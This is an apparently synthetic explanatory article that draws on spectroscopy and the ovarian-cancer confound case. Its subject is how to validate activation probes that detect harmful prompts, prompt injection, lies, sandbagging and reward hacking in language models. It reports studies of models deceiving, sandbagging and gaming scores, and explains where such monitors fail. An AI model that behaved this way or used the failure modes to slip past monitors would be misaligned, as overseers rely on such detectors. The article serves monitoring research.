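# Validating detectors built on language model activations: lessons from spectroscopy classifiers

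## Spectra and model activations as data for classifiers

Chemometrics is the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, especially spectra. Chemists routinely use it to classify samples, for example to tell whether an olive oil is genuine or whether a urine sample came from a patient or a healthy volunteer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, similarly train small classifiers to flag harmful requests from users and deceptive answers from the model. These classifiers take as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

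In both spectra and model activations, each sample has hundreds or thousands of variables, many of them correlated, and independent samples are often few. A classifier fitted to such data can separate its training samples perfectly and still misclassify new ones. Validation means estimating how well a classifier will do on samples that played no part in building it. Chemists have worked on this problem for decades, so their validation practices are worth studying for anyone who relies on a deception detector.

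### Spectra and the data matrix

A spectrum is a list of intensities along a physical scale. In mass spectrometry, the scale is the mass-to-charge ratio of charged molecules. In near-infrared spectroscopy, it is the wavelength of light, from 780 to 2,500 nanometres, and the instrument records how strongly the sample absorbs at each point. *Applications of NIR Spectroscopy and Chemometrics for Food Authentication and Safety* (Pellicorio, Colombo and Papetti, 2026) attributes the absorption in this range to vibrating chemical bonds, mainly those between hydrogen and carbon, oxygen or nitrogen.

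Neighbouring variables in a spectrum are correlated mainly because a vibrating bond absorbs over a broad band of wavelengths. The O–H bonds of water, for example, produce one band near 1,450 nanometres and another between about 1,900 and 1,950, so adding water to milk changes the absorbance at every wavelength under both bands at once. The grain of a powder also contributes, because it scatters light and can shift a whole spectrum up or down. Instruments add some overlap too. Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Authentication and Quantitative Analysis of Adulteration in Ziziphi Spinosae Semen*, measured a powdered seed used in Chinese medicine, both pure and mixed with cheaper seeds. Their spectra have 1,557 points spaced roughly 4 units apart on the instrument's scale, but the instrument could only resolve features about 8 units wide, so adjacent points partly record the same light.

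Chemists arrange spectra in a matrix *X* with *n* rows, one per sample, and *p* columns, one per wavelength. Another column, *y*, holds what the model should predict. For example, *Multivariate method for prediction of fumonisins B1 and B2 and zearalenone*, a study of mould toxins in Brazilian maize, describes a matrix of 236 rows for one group of toxins and 440 for another, with 4,200 columns of absorbance and a last column for the measured toxin concentration. Medical collections can be much smaller, such as a set of urine spectra from 23 healthy volunteers with 382 channels each.

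Because the variables are correlated, a matrix with thousands of columns contains far fewer independent patterns. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 325 samples, five principal components (weighted combinations of the variables, chosen to capture as much variation as possible) accounted for 99.6% of the variance. Yet the six classes of sample overlapped heavily when plotted along those components. Most of the variation in a spectrum may be unrelated to what the chemist wants to know.

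If *n* is no larger than *p* + 1, a flat boundary can separate any assignment of the samples to two classes, even a random one, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. The 23 urine samples, with 382 channels each, easily meet this condition, so perfect separation of the training data is not evidence that the spectra differ between the classes.

### Activations, pooling and the linear probe

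A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of *d* numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters commonly have *d* between about 3,500 and 5,100, so one activation has about as many entries as one of the maize spectra.

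Texts differ in length, while a classifier needs one row per text. Pooling solves this by reducing the activations of all the tokens to a single vector or score. In mean pooling, the developer averages the activations of a text's *T* tokens:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

A linear probe then computes the score

s = w·x̄ + b

where *w* holds one weight for each of the *d* dimensions, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and *b* is a constant. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that texts of the target class score high and the others low. Because the score is linear, averaging the scores of the separate tokens gives the same number as scoring the average activation.

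Averaging works badly when the harmful part of a text is short. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on prompts with a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt that long, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up less than 0.01% of what is averaged. A probe can instead give more weight to peaks by taking the highest token score, the highest point of a running average, or the highest mean over short windows. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses windows of ten tokens. The drawback of these methods is that a long harmless text offers more chances for a stray high score.

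A conversation is one independent sample, however many tokens it has. Chemists treat repeated scans of a material the same way. Zhang and colleagues, for example, averaged 64 scans of each powder into one spectrum.

Probes are typically trained on a few hundred to a few thousand labelled texts, while the activations have several thousand dimensions, so here too a linear classifier can sometimes separate the training examples however they are labelled. Test sets for the hard cases can be even smaller, even at a large company. The false positive rates that Kramár and colleagues report for harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably held 61 conversations.

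Activations are also redundant, but their redundancy does not depend on the order of the columns. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained a new probe. By repeating this, they found about 20 directions that separated deceptive from honest arguments in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter model.

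The standard classifier for chemical data is partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA). This linear classifier compresses the variables into a few components, chosen to covary as strongly as possible with the class label, and predicts the class from those components. Lee, Liong and Jemain (2018), in *Partial least squares-discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) for classification of high-dimensional (HD) data*, explain that PLS-DA is popular because classical discriminant analysis breaks down when variables are correlated and outnumber the samples, as they do in such data. A fitted two-class PLS-DA model has the same form as a linear probe, with one weight per variable plus a constant, but the weights are computed differently.

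### Measures of performance

A detector turns scores into decisions by flagging every sample that scores above a chosen threshold. The *sensitivity* is the share of positives, such as deceptive texts, that the detector flags at that threshold. The *false positive rate* is the share of negatives that it flags. Chemists and physicians often report the specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold can raise both the sensitivity and the false positive rate, but never reduces either.

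The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) requires no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For example, three deceptive texts and four honest ones form twelve pairs. If the deceptive text scores higher in eleven of them, the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases at the thresholds people would want to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of positive cases at a threshold set for a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns.

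All of these numbers depend on where the test samples come from. *Internal validation* uses samples held back from the collection used to build the model. *External validation* uses samples collected independently, after every choice about the model was final. Papers use these terms inconsistently. In *Patterns of Circulating Inflammatory Biomarkers in Older Persons*, the "external validation set" is a random subset of the study's own participants, which is internal validation under the stricter definition used here. Zhang and colleagues are more careful, calling their held-back samples an internal test set and saying that the method needs testing on new source batches before anyone applies it.

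### What activation detectors are used for

Google has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running Gemini because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas a second language model that reads every request could double the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combine the two, using the probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. The task is hard because harmful requests resemble legitimate ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw, which is ordinary teaching material. New data is also a problem, since probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones.

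Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internals of the Claude models, has shifted towards safety work that it expects to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) describes this shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* and sees growing urgency in improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic's researchers have also built the natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Because the tool returns a description instead of a score like a probe's, sensitivity and false positive rates apply only once a further step turns the description into a yes or no.

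Lindsey argues that this is urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor of written output to catch. Other uses are at the research stage. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when open models game a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. The UK's AI Security Institute is more cautious about monitoring as a whole. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

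### Where the comparison is weaker

Chemists usually have a reference measurement for the label. In the maize study, a separate chemical analysis supplied the toxin concentration, and Zhang and colleagues knew how much foreign seed each mixture contained because they had weighed it. No assay exists for deception or malicious intent. Kramár and colleagues relied on security experts to label many of their texts and on synthetic conversations for others, and for one set of disguised attacks they used an automated rater to check that the response was still harmful. A detector that reproduces the labeller's mistakes will look better than it is, so errors in such labels limit what any validation can establish. The difference from spectroscopy is one of degree, because some medical diagnoses are also judgements and a spectral classifier trained on them has the same problem.

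Texts are also easier to obtain than patients. A developer short of examples can ask a language model for thousands more, and so has somewhat less need than chemists to extract all the information they can from each sample. But the extra texts may not be independent samples. Kramár and colleagues applied a list of known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) to their harmful prompts, which added texts but no new underlying requests. Chemists can also produce many samples from a few sources, as Zhang and colleagues did with 325 powders that came from 15 purchased batches.

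Spectra follow known physics. In the simplest case absorbance obeys the Beer–Lambert law, *A = εcl*, where *ε* is a constant of the substance, *c* its concentration and *l* the length of the light's path through the sample. Scattering in real foods disturbs this proportionality, but the positions of the bands remain interpretable. A chemist therefore has more reason to trust a model for added water if its largest weights are near 1,450 nanometres, where water absorbs, than if it relies on a region without water bands. The entries of an activation have no such meaning known in advance, and their order is arbitrary. Researchers can partly make up for this by examining which texts activate a direction. Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated its reward-hacking direction and found passages about cheating and gaming a metric. This supports the company's interpretation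 of the direction, but the evidence was gathered after the fact, and no theory predicted where the signal should be.

Finally, training can change a language model. Spectrometers also drift, and chemists have to correct for it, but the bonds in water keep absorbing at the same wavelengths. Further training changes the computation that produces the activations, so a probe's old weights are applied to numbers that may no longer carry the same information. Boxo and colleagues found that probes for deceptive arguments performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained for reasoning. These results show that a probe's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another, but they don't show how quickly a probe loses accuracy when its own model is updated.

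## Collecting samples and checking for confounds

A confound is a difference between the classes, other than the one of interest, that a classifier can use to tell them apart. If a laboratory measures every healthy sample on Monday and every cancer sample on Tuesday, a classifier can learn to distinguish the days. Held-back samples from the same collection won't expose the mistake, because they carry the same difference. Collecting more samples in the same way only makes the difference easier to learn. Chemists learned this through problems with a blood test for ovarian cancer.

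### The ovarian cancer spectra

In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that patterns in blood serum could reveal ovarian cancer, even at early stages, when other tests usually miss it. They used a form of mass spectrometry called SELDI-TOF. A technician applies serum to a coated chip that binds one class of proteins, a laser frees the proteins as charged molecules, and the time they take to fly down a tube gives their mass-to-charge ratio, or m/z. Each spectrum recorded intensities at 15,154 m/z values. A search algorithm looked for small sets of these values that separated 50 cancer samples from 50 healthy ones. On 100 held-back samples, the resulting classifier correctly classified all 50 from women with cancer (100% sensitivity) and 47 of the 50 from healthy women. It assigned all 16 samples from women with benign disease to neither class.

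Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, reanalysed three datasets that the group had posted online. Dataset 1 came from the original 216 samples. Dataset 2 came from the same samples, run on a chip with a different coating. Dataset 3 came from new samples, 162 from women with cancer and 91 from healthy women, run on the same type of chip as dataset 2.

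Baggerly and colleagues first had doubts about dataset 1 when they plotted its spectra side by side. The 16 benign spectra looked unlike the other 200 and very much like the spectra in dataset 2. The laboratory had probably changed its procedure, perhaps the type of chip, before it finished the first experiment. A classifier could then recognise benign disease as "other" by detecting the change in procedure rather than a biological difference. Yet the *Lancet* paper had stated that cancer and control samples were run intermingled on the same chips by operators who did not know which was which.

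The patterns also failed to generalize between the datasets. The five m/z values reported for dataset 2 did not separate cancer from healthy samples in dataset 3. The intensity at m/z 435.46 was enough to classify 238 of the 253 samples in dataset 3 correctly, but dataset 2 had a valley at that position instead of a peak. Poor calibration explains part of the mismatch, since the peaks of the two datasets lay more than 1% apart on a scale with a stated accuracy of 0.1%, but correcting for the shift did not restore the separation.

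The most telling result was in dataset 3, where a straight line drawn through the intensities at m/z 2.79 and m/z 245.2 separated all 253 samples perfectly. Both values lie in the instrument's noise region, which should have held no information, and 2.79 is far below the mass of a single amino acid. The difference had to come from how the laboratory had processed the samples.

Overfitting can't explain this result. The spectra contain about 115 million pairs of variables, and for each pair there are at most 63,758 ways to label 253 points so that a straight line separates the two classes. But there are more than 10⁷⁰ ways to choose which 91 samples are healthy. With random labels, the chance that any pair would separate the classes perfectly is below one in 10⁵⁰. A permutation test, which compares a result with those from shuffled labels, would therefore have found the separation highly significant,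 but such a test can't show whether a confound caused it.

Baggerly and colleagues could not reproduce the 2002 result because the original group had irreversibly subtracted the background signal from the first two datasets before posting them. In dataset 3, they also found good separators well above the noise region. Some of those might reflect cancer, but there was no way to tell whether they did, because the noise also separated the classes.

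### The rebuttal and the reply

The original group answered in a 2004 commentary subtitled "Producers and Consumers". The group argued against concluding much from m/z values outside the calibrated range, and said the signal there might come from small molecules that biologists did not yet understand. It also said the laboratory had placed cases and controls at random on every chip, which would rule out a difference in processing. Finally, it pointed to another team that had chosen 18 m/z values on dataset 2 and used them to separate dataset 3 perfectly. Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005) added in *Importance of Communication Between Producers and Consumers of Publicly Available Experimental Data* that people who reuse open data can publish wrong conclusions that talking to the data's producers would have prevented.

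The dispute depended on whether the laboratory had mixed the samples at random. If it had, an instrument fault would have affected both classes alike, and the signal at m/z 2.79 would need some other explanation. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, reported that by December 2004 the group's website described the samples of dataset 3 as "not randomized", so that the group could evaluate a robot that prepared them. They also argued that a difference in processing large enough to show at one m/z value should affect the others too.

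To test the 18 transferable values, they picked 18 m/z values at random and again got near-perfect separation in dataset 3, so the other team's success was no evidence that its particular values were special. Also, 13 of the other team's 18 values changed direction between the datasets, meaning that cancer samples had the higher intensity in one dataset and healthy samples had it in the other. A real marker of cancer should keep its direction, and chance alone would reverse about nine of the 18.

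The group had by then moved to a more precise instrument and reported 100% sensitivity and specificity. In that experiment, the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancers, and a machine breakdown had mainly affected the later spectra. The group replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomize. Planning the order doesn't remove the confound, so the reported accuracy could reflect when the samples were run rather than whether they were cancers.

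Liotta and colleagues had a point about communication, since only the people who produced the spectra knew the run order. That is a reason to publish the run order with the spectra, as Baggerly and colleagues recommended. They also stressed that the experimental design was at fault and that mass spectrometry itself might still work.

### Randomizing, blocking and blinding

Three rules follow from this case. The laboratory should randomize the run order, so that a drifting instrument affects both classes equally. It should also block by batch, putting both classes into every batch in equal proportions. Randomizing alone doesn't guarantee this balance when batches are small. If a technician fills the eight spots of a chip at random from a large, evenly mixed pool, about 29% of chips will hold at least six samples of one class. A blocked design puts four of each on every chip and randomizes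 their positions. Finally, the operators should be blind to the diagnosis. Baggerly and colleagues would ideally blind everyone from the nurse who draws the blood to the technician at the spectrometer.

*The Need for Review and Understanding of SELDI/MALDI Mass Spectroscopy Data* calls for case and control samples to be collected, processed and stored in the same way. Where possible, all the chips should come from one manufacturing lot, and repeat measurements of a sample should be made on different spots, because spot, chip and day can each introduce errors.

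Randomizing samples in the laboratory does not remove differences they already had. If the cancer samples have been frozen for years longer than the controls, the two groups will differ regardless of the order in which they are run. The choice of controls also matters. Earlier ovarian cancer studies had mostly compared patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers, and *A critical assessment of SELDI-TOF-MS for biomarker discovery in serum and tissue* notes that most of the proteins they found were acute-phase reactants, which change with many kinds of inflammation. A classifier built on such proteins detects illness in general. The paper's own study used women with benign tumours as controls instead.

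Run order matters much less for activation detectors than in spectroscopy, because a model that processes the same text twice computes nearly the same activations, whatever else it processed in between. The equivalent of a batch is the source of the text, which can be the dataset, the prompt template, or the person or model that wrote it. Blocking means collecting examples of both classes from every source. Blinding is only partly possible, because someone who writes a harmful prompt knows that it is harmful, but a rater can label a conversation without knowing where it came from or how the probe scored it.

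### Harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets

Many studies of probes for harmful prompts have skipped blocking. They take harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and report near-perfect accuracy. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated this method to find out what the probes had learned. The harmful prompts came from datasets such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from datasets of ordinary instructions and questions, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Each experiment combined one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each. The source of a prompt therefore revealed its label completely, just as the run order revealed the diagnosis in the later cancer data.

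Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on the last layer's activation at the last token. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets exceeded 98% for every combination of model and data. They then tried naive Bayes, which uses only how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. It scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Probes on the model's first layer, where it has hardly begun to process the text, reached 94% to 98%. Because word counts and first-layer activations work this well, separating these datasets evidently takes little understanding of harm.

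These results show that surface cues would be enough, but not that the probes relied on them. To test that, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. (The paper's text and the caption of its results table contradict each other on this result, but the numbers make sense only if "harmless" counts as the right answer.) After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten prompts to change their form as well, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. In a separate test on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80%.

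So these probes can flag a prompt that has no harmful content, but it is less clear which surface feature triggers them. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for replacement words that resembled the originals, which produced odd phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and the paraphrases changed the wording as well as the form. They also did not report whether a harmful prompt usually scored higher than its harmless rewrite. A probe could score the harmful prompt higher in nearly every pair and still flag both prompts.

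The distinction between ranking and flagging also matters for the paper's most striking results. Probes trained with one harmful dataset caught between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so "accuracy" on them is the sensitivity at a threshold carried over from the training data. Near-zero accuracy means almost every score fell below that threshold, but it does not show whether the harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones.

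The results on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts that the probes had not trained on, narrow this down a little. One probe, on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, caught none of the HarmBench prompts and flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. Those 10.2% must have outscored every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC between the two sets cannot exceed 0.898, though it could be anything from 0 to that value. A new threshold would recover much of the detector's performance if the AUROC is near 0.898, but no threshold would if it is near 0.5 or below. A test set with only one class cannot show how well a detector separates harmful from harmless prompts on new datasets.

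Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and 96.5% to 100% of their answers were correct. The models could evidently recognise harmful requests, but the probes could fit the training data without using that information because the source of each prompt already predicted its label.

### Labels without a reference assay

Deception has no reference assay and is harder to label than a harmful request, because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve.

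Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief for some purpose. They give three reasons why a false answer may not qualify. First, it may be a learned response to a cue. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may simply be responding to the name, with no aim of misleading anyone. Second, the model may be role-playing. When a benchmark cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, the model wrote its lie as a scene from a novel, with stage directions about its posture. Third, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity so firmly that Smith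 and colleagues think "honest but mistaken" describes it better than "lying".

Questioning the model twice is the closest thing to an assay. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure, such as a role or a threat, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. A second language model, GPT-5, reviewed the candidates using the correct answers. This review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in the category where a model judges its own earlier statements too kindly. Many apparent lies in the sycophancy tests were probably random variation between two answers.

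The judge needs checking too. Hopkins and colleagues compared it with one human annotator on about ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%. That is too small a sample to establish an error rate. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* notes that a judge can check lies about facts without knowing the model's intentions, but that a model may also lie about how it weighs evidence, and a judge weaker than the model may not notice.

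How much harm label errors do depends on whether they are random. Let α be the share of samples labelled deceptive that are really honest, and β the share labelled honest that are really deceptive. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores within each true class, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A perfect detector would score 0.90 with α and β both at 10%, and 0.75 with both at 25%. Random errors therefore make a good detector look worse, especially at strict thresholds. If 2% of the test samples labelled honest are really deceptive, a perfect detector will show a false positive rate of 2%, and nobody could use that test set to confirm a rate of 1%.

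Labelling errors that follow a pattern can make a probe look better than it is. If a labelling rule counts every change of answer towards the user's opinion as a lie, a probe can score well by learning to detect agreement, without detecting any lies. Labels taken from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, carry a similar risk. Smith and colleagues point out that such labels count a deception as honest unless the model has written down its plan to deceive. A probe that detects only talk about deceiving would pass the test and miss every deception that the model didn't write about.

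Smith and colleagues suggest varying a scenario to see whether the model's behaviour follows its apparent beliefs about the person it is talking to. A poker player would stop bluffing if the opponent could see the cards, whereas a reflexive behaviour would continue whatever the other person knew. These tests take time, so a developer may manage them for only a small part of the test set, but the detector's performance on that part is still worth reporting separately.

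### Checks in order

The checks below run roughly in the order in which a developer can carry them out, starting with the collection of data.

**Matched pairs.** The most direct remedy for a confound is to pair each positive example with a negative one that matches it in everything except the property being detected. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) did this for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to read. In the usual training data, positives are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and negatives are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so the two also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much the agent has just read.

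Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of negative example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the injection's formatting around a harmless notice. At the default threshold, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes across six open models. Their AUROC for separating attacks from twins was still 0.87, so they did detect something about the injection itself. A probe can therefore rank pairs fairly well and still flag both members, a possibility that Wang and colleagues' results don't rule out.

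With the classifier and layer held fixed, each addition mainly removed the shortcut it was meant to remove. The table shows the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged in applications included in their training data. The harmless instructions in the last column were ordinary requests to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop. No probe's training data included any instructions of this kind.

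| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

In applications that the probes had not trained on, the full set of additions cut detection of attacks written as plain text from 89% to 58% at the default threshold, with the classifier held fixed. However, the resulting probe was better at ranking those attacks above their twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78 for the original probe, which also used a different classifier. This suggests that much of the loss came from the threshold.

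Deception probes need the same care with the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models acting as normal assistants and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone revealed the label, and most earlier probes did well on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of a probe trained on true and false answers to the same context barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying, but a probe whose ranking changes so much with the system prompt is not a dependable detector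 of false statements either.

Before concluding that a probe reads the model's internal state, a developer should measure how well a baseline classifier performs using only the text. The baseline can be naive Bayes on words, or something simpler. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers that described only the position in the conversation and the lengths of texts. On the usual test, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. Against clean twins in the applications it had trained on, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

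A good score means different things for different baselines. Text length should be unrelated to whether a message contains an attack, so a high score from length alone points to a fault in the data. A word-based classifier, however, may succeed for legitimate reasons, because the content of a request is what makes it harmful. In that case, the baseline shows only that the test gives no evidence that activations add anything. The probe might still be worth using because it takes little compute to run.

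The comparison between the probe and a text monitor also has to be fair. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of probes for agents that leak secrets, lists as a limitation that its main text monitor was an untuned language model, whereas the probe had training data. In such a comparison, the probe could do better just because it was trained. Kale and Vishwanath found that their matched examples also helped a text-only filter. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed.

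When the data come from several sources, the developer can check how well the source alone predicts the label by scoring each example with the share of positives in its source and computing the AUROC of that score. For Wang and colleagues' pairs of datasets, it would be exactly 1. In an experiment posted to an online forum in 2026, a researcher found an AUROC of 0.946 for a test set of sandbagging (deliberately giving worse answers than one could), because nearly all the deceptive answers were to questions from one exam and nearly all the honest ones were to questions from another.

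Next, a developer can check whether the activations contain information about the source by training a second probe to tell two sources of harmless prompts apart. If it succeeds, and the sources differ in their share of harmful prompts, the main probe could be using the source too. The developer can test this by comparing the main probe's scores across sources for prompts with the same label. This resembles the test at m/z 2.79, where the cancer researchers looked for a signal where there should have been none. Activations have no known noise region, but some inputs can serve the same purpose. For instance, a probe that reads only the system prompt should not be able to predict whether the answer that follows is true.

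**Edited counterparts.** Once the probe exists, the developer can change one feature of an example and check whether the score changes. Wang and colleagues did this with their harmless rewrites. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes tracked truth or a suspected confound. In one of their tests, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction, such as giving the sum in square brackets, while the wrong answer obeyed it. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956, but its scores were reversed on other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer. It reached 1.000 on this test and 0.976 on the flat-earthers and other characters. The second result is better evidence, because the training data made the first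 likely.

Editing samples to remove a confound can easily change more than intended. The forum researcher had trained probes on role-play dialogues and found that the probes usually ranked deceptive sandbagging answers below honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27 on five models. The difference in format was an obvious possible explanation, since the dialogues were free-form and the sandbagging answers were structured responses to multiple-choice questions. The researcher replaced each of 912 responses with one fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer. The AUROC rose from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole response, but fell from 0.577 to 0.385 for one that averaged them over only the last four tokens.

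The researcher had specified this comparison in advance, after exploring it on other models, and the gap between the two changes was far larger than sampling error. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of formatting depends on how the developer pools the tokens. However, the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had justified the label "deceptive", so the experiment does not show that formatting caused the original reversal. An edited counterpart is useful only if its label is still correct.

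These tests also catch only the confounds someone has thought of. On one Gemma model, a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confounds, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. More varied training data may help with unknown confounds. *Telling FIBS* reports that its probes were effective on difficult new tasks after being trained on what it describes as the most diverse set of falsehoods so far.

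## Scaling the variables

After collecting the samples, a developer has to decide whether to rescale the variables before fitting a classifier. Many classifiers give more weight to variables with a larger spread, whether or not those variables help separate the classes. Rescaling changes the spreads, so it can change which samples the classifier flags.

### Five methods and their assumptions

Let *x* be a variable's value in one sample, and let *m* and *s* be the variable's mean and standard deviation over the training samples.

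| Method | New value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | *x* − *m* | Variables with a larger spread deserve more weight |
| Autoscaling | (*x* − *m*) / *s* | All variables deserve the same weight |
| Pareto scaling | (*x* − *m*) / √*s* | Variables with a larger spread deserve more weight, but less than centering gives them |
| Range scaling | (*x* − *m*) / (highest − lowest value) | The range in the training samples is a natural unit for each variable |
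| Log transformation | log *x*, usually followed by centering | Ratios matter more than differences, and all values are positive |

Autoscaling, called standardization in machine learning, gives every variable a standard deviation of 1. Pareto scaling shrinks the differences between standard deviations without removing them, so a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1. Range scaling depends only on each variable's largest and smallest values, so one faulty measurement can distort it. A log transformation makes a doubling count the same at any concentration, and it evens out measurement errors that grow in proportion to the value. It is undefined for zeros and negative numbers, so it can't be used on most activations.

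The choice of scaling method can determine which variables look important. In *Centering, scaling, and transformations*, Van den Berg, Hoefsloot and colleagues (2006) compared eight ways of preparing measurements of metabolites, the small molecules that a cell makes and consumes. Their data covered 140 variables in each of 13 experiments, in which a bacterium grew on one of four carbon sources. Metabolite concentrations can differ 5,000-fold, but an abundant metabolite is not necessarily important. After applying each method, they ranked the metabolites by their contribution to the first three principal components.

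With the same measurements, the metabolite glyceraldehyde-3-phosphate, an intermediate in the breakdown of sugar, ranked 1st after range scaling and 11th after autoscaling. It ranked 38th after level scaling, which divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation, and 71st after centering alone.

Zero has no logarithm, so Van den Berg and colleagues replaced zeros with 1 before the log transformation. The smallest real peaks were around 1,000, which puts a missing peak about three units below them on a base-10 log scale. The size of this gap depends entirely on the number chosen to replace zero.

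They preferred autoscaling and range scaling, partly because these removed the link between a metabolite's rank and its abundance. They also expected a change of carbon source to affect many metabolites at once, and the results from these two methods fitted that expectation. But they had no independent list of the metabolites that mattered, and the same paper warns against "method mining", which means trying methods until the results look right. The two methods' rankings were also less stable than most of the others when they left out some of the experiments.

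Classification accuracy is a firmer standard, but it doesn't single out one scaling method either. *Weighted Scaling Approach for Metabolomics Data Analysis* (Biswas, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested scaling methods with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a sample the most common label among the training samples closest to it. On blood samples from 134 people with and without breast cancer, Pareto scaling, range scaling and autoscaling all reached accuracies between 98.4% and 98.6%. On 197 samples from people with and without chronic fatigue syndrome, range scaling reached 85.3% and autoscaling 83.7%, but Pareto scaling reached only 79.3%.

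Extreme values reduced accuracy far more than a poor choice of scaling method did. When Biswas and colleagues replaced 3% of the chronic fatigue measurements with numbers drawn from above the highest value in the dataset, accuracy with autoscaling fell to 66.6%, and the other standard methods did about as badly. With a version of autoscaling that gives less weight to extreme values, accuracy was 88.7%. They proposed this version themselves, and the outliers were severe, but it has an advantage because a few huge values inflate a variable's standard deviation, and dividing by an inflated standard deviation shrinks the differences among ordinary samples.

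### Why spectroscopists correct rows instead of columns

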